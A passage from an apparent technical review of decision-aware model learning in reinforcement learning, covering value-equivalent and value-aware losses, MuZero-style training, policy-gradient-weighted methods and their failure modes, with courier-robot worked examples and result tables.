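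In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with maximum-likelihood models of the same capacity. Both kinds learned from transitions collected by a random policy (1,000,000, according to the listed settings). The tasks were Four Rooms, cart-pole and Catch, a 250-state game in which a paddle must intercept falling balls. In Four Rooms and Catch, the researchers limited capacity by restricting the rank of the transition matrices. A rank-20 model, for example, has only 20 basic next-state distributions per action, and its prediction for every state must be a mixture of them. For cart-pole, they similarly restricted a neural network's weight matrices and used squared prediction error in place of likelihood.

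Over 30 runs per setting, they report that the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models' capacity was very limited. One set of tests gave these models an unfair advantage, because $\mathcal{V}$ contained true value functions that the researchers had calculated from the environment, which a real learner doesn't have. In the other tests, $\mathcal{V}$ contained only functions that the agent could represent, such as indicators for clusters of similar states or, for cart-pole, five randomly initialised networks redrawn at every training step. The value-equivalent models still did better, so their better results did not depend on the extra information. But a random policy collected all the data, and the tasks were small enough for it to cover them well.

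Later experiments varied what the model had to match. In the 104-state Four Rooms, Grimm and colleagues trained models of ranks from 20 to 104 on the values of 100,000 policies. As the rank fell, models trained only on deterministic policies planned better than those trained on stochastic ones. The theory suggests this result, because matching only deterministic policies leaves a larger set of acceptable models, which is more likely to include one that a small class can represent. *Approximate Value Equivalence* varied the rank from 1 to 101 and the number of random functions in $\mathcal{V}$ from 1 to 19. Some low-rank models planned better when they had fewer functions to match, which fits the trade-off in the bound.

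The largest test used MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Grimm and colleagues argue that its training loss roughly enforces proper value equivalence for only the current policy. They also trained the model to predict the values of stored past policies. On 57 Atari games, with three runs each, the modified version's average score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and equal in 4 ($p=0.044$). This is modest support for covering more policies, since any additional prediction task might have helped the network learn.

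### What the agent gives up

A value-equivalent model may be useless when the rewards change. The courier could use a model in which the ice always holds and a delivery across it pays 5, which gives the ice its correct value today. If tomorrow's parcel pays 30, the ice is worth 15, but the model has no slip probability from which to calculate this. Replacing 5 with 30 would give twice the true value, so the courier can no longer re-plan immediately when the reward changes.

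*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a maze with a single goal. The value of a state depends only on its distance from the goal, so values alone cannot identify which of several equally distant states an action leads to. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, uses this ambiguity by requiring only that a predicted state have the right value for the goal.

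Training for more goals removes the ambiguity. With exact values and finitely many states, Letcher and colleagues prove that one generic reward function is enough to identify a deterministic environment. For a stochastic one, their guarantee requires at least as many reward functions as states. In practice they needed fewer, recovering the dynamics of three versions of Four Rooms almost perfectly from agents trained on 1, 4 and 20 goals, with more goals needed as the environment became more random. A model that must serve many different rewards therefore has to be close to the true dynamics, so a small model class can leave out less of them.

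A value-equivalent model is also harder to check. Grimm and colleagues plotted trajectories from one trained to give every policy in Four Rooms its true value. Many of the moves were diagonal, which the environment does not allow. Someone who saw only the trajectories would reasonably conclude that the model was broken, but comparing its predicted states with real ones would not show whether it was good for planning.

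Finally, the definition does not require the model to be accurate for policies outside $\Pi$, yet planning searches for a policy better than those the agent already has. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found in experiments that MuZero's learned model evaluated policies poorly when it had not seen them in training, which limited how much planning could improve the current policy. MuZero's search reduces the problem by favouring actions to which its learned policy already gives high probability, where the model is more accurate.

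## How are decision-aware models trained?

A decision-aware loss weights prediction errors by how much they affect the agent's choices, but the agent can't compute that effect until it has mostly solved the task. Each method therefore uses something the agent can already compute, such as its current value estimates, the results of a search or the gradient of its current policy.

### Errors weighted by value

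Suppose the courier robot's state is its position in metres along and across the path. The robot moves to (3, 1). Its current value function assigns 4 to each metre along the path and 0.5 to each metre across, so this state has a value of 12.5. One model predicted that the robot would stop short, another that it would drift sideways, and a third that it would do a little of both.

| Model | Predicted state | Squared error | Value of predicted state | Squared value error | Gradient-weighted error |
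|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (2.7, 1) | 0.09 | 11.3 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Sideways | (3, 1.8) | 0.64 | 12.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mixed | (2.9, 1.8) | 0.65 | 12.5 | 0 | 0.32 |

By squared error, the short model is about seven times better than the sideways model. By squared value error, it is nine times worse.

The true value function is unknown during training. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed a worst-case loss, which uses whichever function in a chosen set $\mathcal{V}$ makes the model's error largest:

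$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\left[\sup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big)v(s')\Big|^2\right].$$

This method is called value-aware model learning (VAML). By Pinsker's inequality, the loss is at most $2V_{\max}^2$ times the average KL divergence, so a model with a very small divergence also has a small loss. But a small loss doesn't imply a small divergence. For example, if $\mathcal{V}$ contained only constant functions, every model would have a loss of zero.

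The choice of $\mathcal{V}$ can change which model ranks higher. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when $\mathcal{V}$ contains all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, minimising the VAML loss is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance. For a single predicted state, the Wasserstein distance is its distance from the real one, 0.3 for the short model and 0.8 for the sideways model. This broad set therefore ranks the short model higher, as squared error does. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends measuring distance in a way that reflects value. If a metre along the path counts as 4 and a metre across as 0.5, the distances become 1.2 and 0.4, and the sideways model again ranks higher.

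Wei and colleagues report that VAML led to smaller value errors and higher return than maximum likelihood on a small problem with a low-resolution model class. But VAML requires minimising over models while maximising over the value functions in $\mathcal{V}$, which is difficult unless $\mathcal{V}$ has a simple form.

A year later, Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the worst case with the agent's current value estimate. The resulting algorithm, IterVAML, repeats four steps:

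1. Collect transitions from the environment.
2. Fit the model so that its expected next-state value, under the current estimate $\hat V_k$, matches the value of the observed next state:
$$\hat M_{k+1}=\arg\min_{m\in\mathcal{C}}\frac1n\sum_i\Big|\hat V_k(s'_i)-\sum_{s'}m(s'\mid s_i,a_i)\hat V_k(s')\Big|^2.$$
3. Fit the reward function, if it is unknown.
4. Use the new model for one round of Bellman updates to get $\hat V_{k+1}$, and act greedily on the result.

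The model has to give the correct expected value for only one value function at a time. Even a model that can predict only a single next state can do this by predicting one whose value equals the average value of the true next states. When the value estimates change, it can predict a different state.

Farahmand proves that, for a convex model class, the learned model's squared error in the expected next-state value is at most the smallest in the class plus a term that approaches zero as the amount of data grows. With unlimited data, IterVAML therefore finds the best model in the class for the current value estimate. The guarantee for the final policy is much weaker because it multiplies the largest model error by a coverage factor and by $2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 19,600 for a discount factor of 0.99. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to later work.

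In practice, IterVAML needs the value of states that the model predicts, and a neural network's value estimates can be wildly wrong for states unlike its training data. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced VaGraM, which evaluates the value function only near the real next state. It approximates the function there by a straight line and weights each coordinate's error by the squared slope:

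$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial s_i}\Big|_{s'}\right)^2(\hat s_i-s'_i)^2.$$

This is the last column of the table. The courier's value function is already linear, so VaGraM's loss equals the squared value error for the short and sideways models. It differs for the mixed model, whose two errors cancel in value but still add up in VaGraM's loss. (Wei and colleagues print the formula without squaring the slope, but their derivation implies the square. Without it, an error in a coordinate where value falls would lower the loss.)

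VaGraM converged to much the same solution as maximum likelihood when trained with large networks on two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for robot benchmarks. It did better only when the network had fewer layers or the state included added distracting dimensions. This is expected because a model class that contains the true dynamics also contains the minimiser of both losses.

### Rewards, values and policies in a latent space

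MuZero never predicts the next observation. It encodes the current observation as a latent state and predicts only the quantities its search needs:

1. Take a stretch of recorded play and encode its first observation.
2. Feed the latent state and the action actually taken into the dynamics model to get the next latent state, and repeat for $K$ steps.
3. From each latent state, predict the reward $\hat r_j$, the value $\hat v_j$ and the policy $\hat p_j$.
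4. Compare these with the observed reward $r_{t+j}$, an estimate $z_{t+j}$ of the return that followed, and the proportions $\pi_{t+j}$ in which MuZero's tree search tried each action at that point.
5. Add up the errors and adjust the encoder, dynamics model and predictions together.

The loss, apart from a penalty on large weights, is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(\hat r_j,r_{t+j})+\ell_v(\hat v_j,z_{t+j})+\ell_p(\hat p_j,\pi_{t+j})\Big].$$

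MuZero's search produces better policy targets than its network's predictions, and training the network on those targets improves later searches. In chess, shogi and Go, MuZero played at least as well as AlphaZero, which had been given the rules. This result shows that the whole system works, but it doesn't isolate how much the loss contributes.

*λ-AC* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) compares a simplified form of MuZero's value loss with IterVAML's. Both losses evaluate the predicted state with the current value function. IterVAML's target is the value of the corresponding real state, while MuZero's is the reward from that state plus the discounted value of the next real state. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) treats both as members of a family of losses whose targets extend $b$ real steps past the predicted state, with $b=0$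 for IterVAML and $b=1$ for the simplified MuZero loss.

The difference can change which model has the lower loss. Suppose the robot then moves from (3, 1) to a state valued at 13, receives no reward, and uses a discount factor of 0.9. The MuZero target is then 11.7 instead of 12.5. The short model's loss falls from 1.44 to 0.16 and the sideways model's rises from 0.16 to 1.44, so the short model now has the lower loss. The order changes because the robot's value estimates for the two real states are inconsistent. MuZero's loss also trains the value function, so this inconsistency should shrink during training.

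Values and rewards can provide too little information for learning a good encoder. Later systems therefore add a latent-consistency loss, which compares each predicted latent state with the encoding $\phi$ of the real observation at that step:

$$\sum_j\big\|\hat z_j-\phi(s_{t+j})\big\|^2.$$

Here $\hat z_j$ is the predicted latent state. Training treats the encoding on the right as a fixed target, so this term does not adjust the encoder to make the targets easier to predict.

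Voelcker and colleagues tested both additions on a simulated walking robot, with eight runs per setting. An explicit latent space greatly improved every method. IterVAML needed the consistency loss to avoid diverging, but MuZero could work without it, perhaps because its value target includes real rewards. They conclude that earlier failures of IterVAML were largely due to how others had built the model. Adding the consistency loss makes the method less purely decision-aware, because it is a prediction loss, though it applies to a learned code rather than raw observations.

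TD-MPC is trained to predict the same mixture of values, rewards and latent states. It plans by searching over short action sequences, using a learned value function to estimate the return after each sequence ends. Wei and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed DreamerV3, a leading earlier system, on 104 continuous control tasks with one set of hyperparameters.

### Errors weighted by the policy gradient

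Some agents improve a policy directly by following the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the return fastest. A model for such an agent has to get this gradient right. Policy-aware model learning (PAML), as Wei and colleagues describe it, minimises the difference between the gradient estimated from real trajectories and the one estimated from the model's:

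$$\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tF(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat M,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tF(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big\|,\qquad F(s,a)=Q(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

On a linear control problem, PAML learned more slowly than maximum likelihood and ended up with a worse policy, but it did much better when the state included irrelevant dimensions. On MuJoCo tasks, the two methods did equally well with or without irrelevant dimensions.

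Gradient-aware model-based policy search (GAMPS) keeps the likelihood but gives each recorded transition a weight:

$$\gamma^t\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\right)\sum_{i=0}^{t}\big\|\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\big\|.$$

The product corrects for the data coming from an older policy, $\pi_b$. The sum is large when the current policy was far from certain to take the actions that led to this transition, so the model learns most from transitions that could still change the policy. For example, with two actions and a single parameter for the log-odds between them, an action taken with probability 0.5 adds 0.5 to the sum, while one taken with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01.

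The product can become very large over long trajectories. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the product exceeds 13,000 after 100 steps. Still, GAMPS estimated policy gradients accurately in a grid world even when its model could use only the action, not the state, to make predictions. On two MuJoCo tasks with a fixed dataset, it produced better policies than maximum likelihood did.

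Wei and colleagues class GAMPS as a distribution correction method. The other methods in this class mostly reweight the likelihood towards the states and actions of the current policy, partly because a model fitted equally to all past data tends to predict the newest data worst. Transition occupancy matching (TOM) gives more weight to transitions that resemble the current policy's. On MuJoCo tasks, TOM learned faster than MBPO, which trains its model by ordinary likelihood, and did significantly better than VaGraM in all but one environment. Part of the benefit of decision-aware training may therefore come from fitting the model to the states the current policy visits, which doesn't require weighting errors by value.

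### Differentiating through the critic or the planner

Nikishin and colleagues' method, Optimal Model Design (OMD), nests one training problem inside another. On cart-pole, their small return-trained models outperformed likelihood-trained ones. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) describes the steps and extends the method to teams of agents. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $w$ the parameters of a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action.

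1. Train the critic on the model's transitions until its Bellman error $L_{\text{model}}(w,\theta)$ is at a minimum. Call the result $w^*(\theta)$.
2. Measure the same critic's Bellman error on real transitions, $L_{\text{true}}(w^*)$.
3. Change $\theta$ so that a critic trained in the new model would have a lower real error.

The third step needs the derivative of the trained critic with respect to the model. At the minimum, $\nabla_wL_{\text{model}}(w^*,\theta)=0$, and this remains true as $\theta$ changes. Differentiating the condition gives

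$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{ww}L_{\text{model}}\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\theta}L_{\text{model}}.$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the real error, and an iterative solver avoids computing the inverse matrix.

The method would solve the courier's original problem, in which maximum likelihood set the shared slip probability $q$ to 0.14 and sent the robot over the ice. On the same data, the real Bellman error is lowest when $q$ is about 0.4, which is high enough to send the robot along the path. The ice strongly influences this estimate, despite its small share of the data, because its value is more sensitive to $q$. Raising $q$ from 0.14 to 0.5 lowers the critic's value by 3.6 for the ice and by only 0.6 for the path.

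OMD's outer loss is a Bellman error, so it still optimises a proxy for return. Amoh and colleagues report rewards four to six times higher with their multi-agent version. Their system also changes what the agents communicate and the order in which they act, so the gain can't be attributed to the model's loss alone.

Other methods differentiate through the planner. The cross-entropy method samples many action sequences, keeps the best few and samples again near them. A differentiable version, DCEM, lets the designer adjust the model's parameters to raise the real return of the resulting plans. Wei and colleagues report that DCEM matched Dreamer, an established model-based agent, on two MuJoCo tasks with about a tenth of the data. TreeQN turns a short look-ahead search into layers of a network. It outperformed a standard model-free agent in all but one of the Atari games tested, though searching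 further ahead made no visible difference in those games. Like Reward Based Model Search, both methods train the model through the decisions it leads to, but they use gradients instead of testing changes to one parameter at a time.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and policy to maximise the same quantity, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real expected return. If all rewards are positive, then for any model and policy,

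$$\log\mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tr_t\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat M,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\tilde r_t\Big],$$

$$\tilde r_t=(1-\gamma)\log r_t+\log\frac{M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat M(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

The agent plans in its model with the modified reward $\tilde r$, which penalises transitions that are likelier in the model than in reality.

If the model class is unrestricted, the best model for this objective differs from the true one by giving each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. Suppose a one-step task gives a reward of 10 or 1 with equal chance, so that its expected return is 5.5. With the true probabilities, the bound is only 3.16. The best model predicts the higher reward with probability 10/11, which raises the bound to exactly 5.5. The correction term is essential because, with the original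 rewards, the same model would overestimate the expected return as 9.18. Over several steps, this version of the bound may stay below the true return, though Eysenbach and colleagues also give a more complicated version that can become exact.

The agent has no access to the true transition probabilities, so it trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from those generated by the model. If $C$ is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$ estimates the log ratio in the formula. Training alternates between improving the policy on simulated transitions with modified rewards and updating the classifier and the model. The agent occasionally collects new data from the environment. The model's updates favour transitions that lead to high value and that the classifier classifies as real.

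The guarantee holds only for a perfect classifier, and the deep-learning version also departs from the theory in other ways. Eysenbach and colleagues report that the method was competitive with earlier model-based methods and better on some tasks that are hard to explore. Wei and colleagues report that it often beat MBPO by a large margin on robot tasks with contact and sparse rewards. They class it as a control-as-inference method because it treats high return as an observation and infers which trajectories could have produced it. VMBPO, an earlier method of this kind, used the reward itself instead of its logarithm. Its objective is an upper bound on return that favours policies with variable results.

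### Optimism and pessimism

A loss can also combine likelihood with the value that the model predicts. The sign of the value term depends on whether the agent can gather more data. RAMBO, a method for learning from a fixed data set, lowers the model's predicted value for the current policy while keeping the likelihood of the recorded transitions high. This makes the model pessimistic mainly where there are no data, which discourages the policy from going there. Such pessimism is sensible when the agent cannot test promising predictions. RAMBO had the best overall results among the methods compared on four MuJoCo tasks with recorded data.

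An agent that is still acting may never collect the data needed to correct its model. Suppose a courier robot can cross ice or take a path, and its model has a separate slip probability for each surface but starts with an estimate of 0.9 for the path. The path then looks worse than the ice, so the robot never takes it. Its predictions for the ice are as good as they can be, but it has no data on the path. The model class contains the truth, so the problem is missing data rather than misspecification. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed adding the best return achievable under the model to the likelihood. This favours a lower slip probability for the path, so the robot tries it and collects data that confirm or correct that estimate.

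Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, apply the idea to pretrained latent world models, whose plans often fail when lighting, colours or shapes differ from those in training. An existing method, AdaJEPA, updates the model during a task to predict the latest transitions better. Their method, OpTTA, adds a term for the planner's cost:

$$L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha_k\,L_{\text{plan}}.$$

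At each replanning step $k$, the planner produces 200 candidate action sequences, and the robot carries out the first action of the best one. $L_{\text{plan}}$ is the average predicted distance from the goal over all 200 candidates. OpTTA holds the actions fixed and updates part of the model with one gradient step, so that the model predicts the same actions will bring the robot closer to the goal. The prediction loss on the last five transitions keeps the model consistent with what the robot has observed. The weight $\alpha_k$ starts at zero and rises during the task, and the model returns to its pretrained state afterwards. The method needs no value function, which these models usually lack.

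The table gives the percentage of tasks solved when the researchers corrupted the camera images with blur, darkening and similar changes, and adapted only the part of the model that predicts the next latent state. The task in PushT is to push a block into place, in Reacher to move an arm to a target, and in TwoRoom to navigate between rooms.

| Task and model | No adaptation | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
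| PushT, LeWorldModel | 58.5 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| PushT, temporal straightening | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 45.3 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Reacher, LeWorldModel | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

Optimism usually helped, but both kinds of adaptation made navigation worse, and Mete and colleagues don't know why. In two further tests, reversing the sign of the planning term, even with a small weight, led to lower success rates than AdaJEPA (32.7% against 44.7% on PushT and 60.7% against 70.7% on Reacher). When OpTTA applied optimism to only the best candidate plan instead of all 200, success on Reacher fell from 75.3% to 65.3%, below AdaJEPA's result.

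The evidence for why optimism works is less consistent. OpTTA did not reliably predict the agent's own transitions better than AdaJEPA. On Reacher, OpTTA was more accurate on a successful trajectory that the agent had never produced, which fits the theory. On PushT, the two methods were about equally accurate on such a trajectory, although OpTTA solved many more tasks.

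## Where do decision-aware losses go wrong?

If the model class contains the true dynamics, maximum likelihood finds them given enough data of the right kind. But in a stochastic environment, some decision-aware losses can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one, however much data the agent has. Even in a deterministic environment, these losses may need an impractical amount of data to distinguish the two models.

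### A wrong model with a lower loss

MuZero computes its loss by replaying recorded actions in the model and comparing the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. Jiang isolates the reward part and gives a two-step example in which this part alone selects the wrong model. Whatever the agent does first, it moves to state A or state C with equal chance, and then it goes left or right. The following rewards give the values he reports. The agent receives 1 for going left in A or right in C, and 0 for going right in A or left in C. Either action in a third state, B, gives a reward of 1/2, but the agent never reaches B in the real environment.

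The best policy goes left in A and right in C, and earns 1. The data come from an agent that acts at random, and the learner compares the true model with one in which every transition leads to B.

Suppose the recorded second action was left. The recorded reward is 1 if the agent was in A and 0 if it was in C. The true model draws its own state, A or C, independently of what really happened, so its predicted reward differs from the recorded reward half the time, and its expected squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its squared error is 1/4. These figures are the same if the recorded action was right instead of left. Even with unlimited data, the learner therefore chooses the wrong model, which assigns the best policy a value of 1/2 instead of 1.

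An agent that re-plans in A or C will still act correctly there. But if it could also take a guaranteed reward of 0.7 at the start, the wrong model would lead it to do so, and it would earn 0.3 less on average than it could have.

Half of the true model's loss comes from its own random sampling. If the learner averaged many predictions before comparing them with the recorded reward, both models would predict 1/2 and have a loss of 1/4. Averaging still wouldn't favor the true model, because the replayed actions can't depend on which state the model has reached, and every fixed sequence of actions earns 1/2 on average in both models. Their average rewards differ only under a policy that reacts to the state.

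The example does not require B to be absent from the data, since Jiang notes that the real environment could sometimes lead there too. However, it leaves out MuZero's value and policy terms, which might expose the error. Jiang also cites work suggesting that the reward loss may be sound for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

### Correcting the penalty on randomness

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* shows that the same sampling problem affects value-aware losses generally. It calls a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can select an imperfect model even though the class contains a perfect one. IterVAML, for example, should match the model's expected next-state value to the real one. If the learner estimates the model's expectation from a single sampled state $\hat s$, the expected loss is

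$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat M}[V(\hat s)]-\mathbb{E}_{M}[V(s')]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{\hat M}\big(V(\hat s)\big)+\mathrm{Var}_{M}\big(V(s')\big).$$

The first term is the error that training should reduce, and the last doesn't depend on the model. The middle term penalises the model for being random, even when the environment is random too.

The robot that can jump a ditch gets 1 for landing safely and −4 for falling in. If the true probability of success is 0.7, a jump is worth −0.5 on average, so the robot should stay put. The model class allows any probability of success.

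| Predicted chance of success | Jump's value in the model | Expected loss with one sample | Loss without the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (true) | −0.5 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The one-sample loss is lowest for a model in which jumps never fail, so the robot jumps. Maximum likelihood would have learned the correct success probability of 0.7. Averaging more samples per prediction reduces the bias. The loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9 with two samples and 0.72 with ten, which is low enough for the robot to stay put.

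The paper's correction, calibrated VAML (CVAML), estimates the unwanted variance from the samples and subtracts it. For $k\ge2$ samples with average value $\bar V$, the loss becomes

$$\big(\bar V-V(s')\big)^2-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(V(\hat s_i)-\bar V\big)^2.$$

(The paper puts $1/k$ in front of the sum, which is exact only for two samples.) The correction is possible because the agent can draw any number of next states from its model, whereas the real environment usually supplies only one.

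MuZero-style training also uses the loss to learn the value function, and subtracting the variance doesn't fix the problem this causes. Even a model with the right probabilities may sample a safe landing when the real robot fell. Training then pulls the value of a safe landing towards −4. If only such comparisons trained these values, both outcomes would end up at the average, −0.5, and the agent could no longer tell a landing from a fall. The paper therefore recommends using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function with ordinary temporal-difference updates, which move each real state's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the state that actually followed.

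A deterministic model has no variance to penalise, but it can still predict a single state whose value equals the correct average. The paper proves that such a state exists if the states form a connected space and the value function is continuous. But Jiang's state B shows that a predicted state can have the right value for the random policy that gathered the data and the wrong value for the best policy.

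The first test of the correction used 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, with a fixed policy, known rewards and models of limited rank. CVAML gave lower value errors than the other losses, including KL divergence, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems, because the models started out very random and training didn't correct the values.

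On seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog robots, the correction clearly improved stochastic models trained with the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid. It made less difference on the dog or with the IterVAML-style loss. Deterministic models, which need no correction, did best on the humanoid. Stochastic models did better on the dog even though the simulator is deterministic, perhaps because their randomness makes it harder for the learned value function to exploit model errors.

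*λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the λ-AC study, tested randomness more directly by adding noise to a robot's actions after recording them. Voelcker and colleagues report that the bias in MuZero's value learning measurably affected performance. They recommend an IterVAML-style loss for random environments and MuZero's loss for deterministic ones, where its use of real rewards gives a better learning signal. The recommendation for deterministic environments looks less secure now, because the IterVAML-style loss also did better in the 2025 experiments, which all used deterministic simulators.

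### Every state covered, but not every sequence

The environment in Jiang's second example is deterministic. The agent takes $H$ actions, each L or R, and the state is a string of letters. The real environment appends an L whatever the agent does, so only one state is possible at each step. The last action earns a reward of 1 if it is L and 0 if it is R. The wrong model appends the agent's action instead, so its state records the whole action history. Its rewards match the real ones, except that it predicts a reward of 100 if the agent chooses R at every step.

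An agent that acts at random visits every real state in every episode and tries each action there half the time. No policy's coverage factor is above 2, which is close to the best possible. But the two models predict different rewards only for an episode in which every action is R, which has probability $(1/2)^H$. With 20 steps, that is about one episode in a million, and 10,000 episodes have only a 1% chance of including one. Until one occurs, the reward loss is zero for both models. A planner that uses the wrong model will choose R at every step because the model predicts a reward of 100, but the actual reward is zero.

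Maximum likelihood needs almost no data here. The first recorded R before the last step rules out the wrong model, which predicts that the next state is a string containing an R when the real next state has none. The reward loss does not use the states, so the relevant coverage is of whole action sequences, and the coverage factor for the all-R policy is $2^H$.

One could object that the data are inadequate because they contain almost none of the states that the wrong model visits. Jiang finds this reasonable but points out that the objection fails for a latent model, which could store the history in its own code while the data cover every real state. He also suggests measuring coverage over the states that the plan visits in the model instead of in the environment. The data would be insufficient by this measure, and because the agent can examine its own model, it could in principle avoid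 such plans.

### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

Trained agents show a milder form of the same weakness. Grimm and colleagues showed that MuZero's loss roughly enforces proper value equivalence only for the policy that gathered the data. Experiments by He examined how far the learned model's accuracy extends to other policies, using 30 separately trained agents on cart-pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing game) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

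To measure the model's error for a sequence of actions, the researchers started from a state that MuZero had reached, added up the discounted rewards in the real game and in the model, and took the difference. For a policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences it would produce. They made three comparisons:

- **MuZero's own policy.** Errors were close to zero over short stretches but grew steadily up to the lengths used in training, which were 10 steps in cart-pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data.
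- **All possible action sequences.** These were 8 actions long in cart-pole and 4 in the other games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be.
- **The same agent's policies at other stages of training.** Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the policies' rewards hardly differ over 5 steps.

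The last comparison matters most for planning, because a planner can't identify a better policy if the model assigns that policy the wrong value. One experiment ran MuZero's tree search with the learned model and with the true dynamics, replacing the learned value function with random rollouts so that any benefit had to come from the model. When the search started with equal prior weight on every action, the learned model supported some planning in cart-pole, though much less than the true dynamics did, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When MuZero's learned policy guided the search, planning gave a limited improvement over the policy alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout.

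This test is harsher than normal play, where MuZero relies on its value function to avoid long rollouts. Here the search could look up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead in the three games, far beyond the training lengths in the last two. When the search used the value function, planning did substantially better than the learned policy alone throughout training, although much of that gain may have come from the value function itself. The agents also lacked the latent-consistency loss of later systems, so the results may not apply to those systems. For the original MuZero, the results suggest that planning can improve the policy only a little before the agent needs new data, which reduces the data savings that are the main attraction of a learned model.

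### Poor value estimates and easy targets

Value-aware losses also depend on a value estimate that is poor early in training. Suppose a courier robot has never delivered a parcel and values every state at zero. Every model then has a value-aware loss of zero, so the robot learns nothing about its own movements until it happens to find a reward.

A misleading value estimate can be worse, because it can make training favour the wrong model. The courier's eventual values change by 4 per metre along the path and 0.5 per metre across it, so a model that stops 0.3 metres short is worse than one that drifts 0.8 metres sideways. If an early estimate swapped these two rates, the losses would be 0.02 for the first model and 10.24 for the second.

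The usual remedy is to add the latent-consistency loss. The model can then learn how the environment moves before the value estimates are any good, which helps most when rewards are rare. However, the encoder also produces the codes that the model has to predict. As Jiang explains, training the two together can reward an encoder that makes its targets easy instead of useful. With a stochastic latent model $\hat P$ fitted by likelihood, and an encoder $\phi$, the expected loss for one state and action is

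$$\mathrm{entropy}\big(P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big),$$

where $P_\phi$ is the true distribution of the next code. Only the second term measures the model's error. The first is unavoidable randomness, but its size depends on the encoder, and the learner sees only the sum.

Suppose a robot presses a button and a lamp turns red or green with equal chance. The robot then opens one of two doors, one red and one green. The door that matches the lamp's colour hides a prize with probability 0.9, and the other door hides one with probability 0.1. In the data, the robot opened doors at random. One encoder keeps the lamp's colour and the other drops it. Both record whether the robot has the prize, so both can predict the rewards from their codes.

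| Encoder | Loss on the lamp (bits) | Loss on the prize (bits) | Total | Part due to model error | Best chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the colour | 1 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Drops the colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

The encoder that drops the colour has the lower loss because it never has to predict the lamp, but the robot then has to guess between the doors. Jiang expects the approach to work in theory if the true latent dynamics are deterministic, because the first term is then zero for a good encoder. Holding the target code fixed during each update removes the direct incentive to simplify it, but doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the information the agent needs.

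The consistency loss can also conflict with the value-aware loss. With squared error, it trains a deterministic model to predict the average next code. Unless the value function is linear, the value of that average can differ from the average value of the possible next codes. For example, if a robot passes a pillar on the left or the right with equal chance, and both sides have a value of 10, the average position is inside the pillar and may have a value of 0. A stochastic model could represent both sides, but the stochastic models in the 2025 experiments were Gaussian, so they would give the highest density to the middle.

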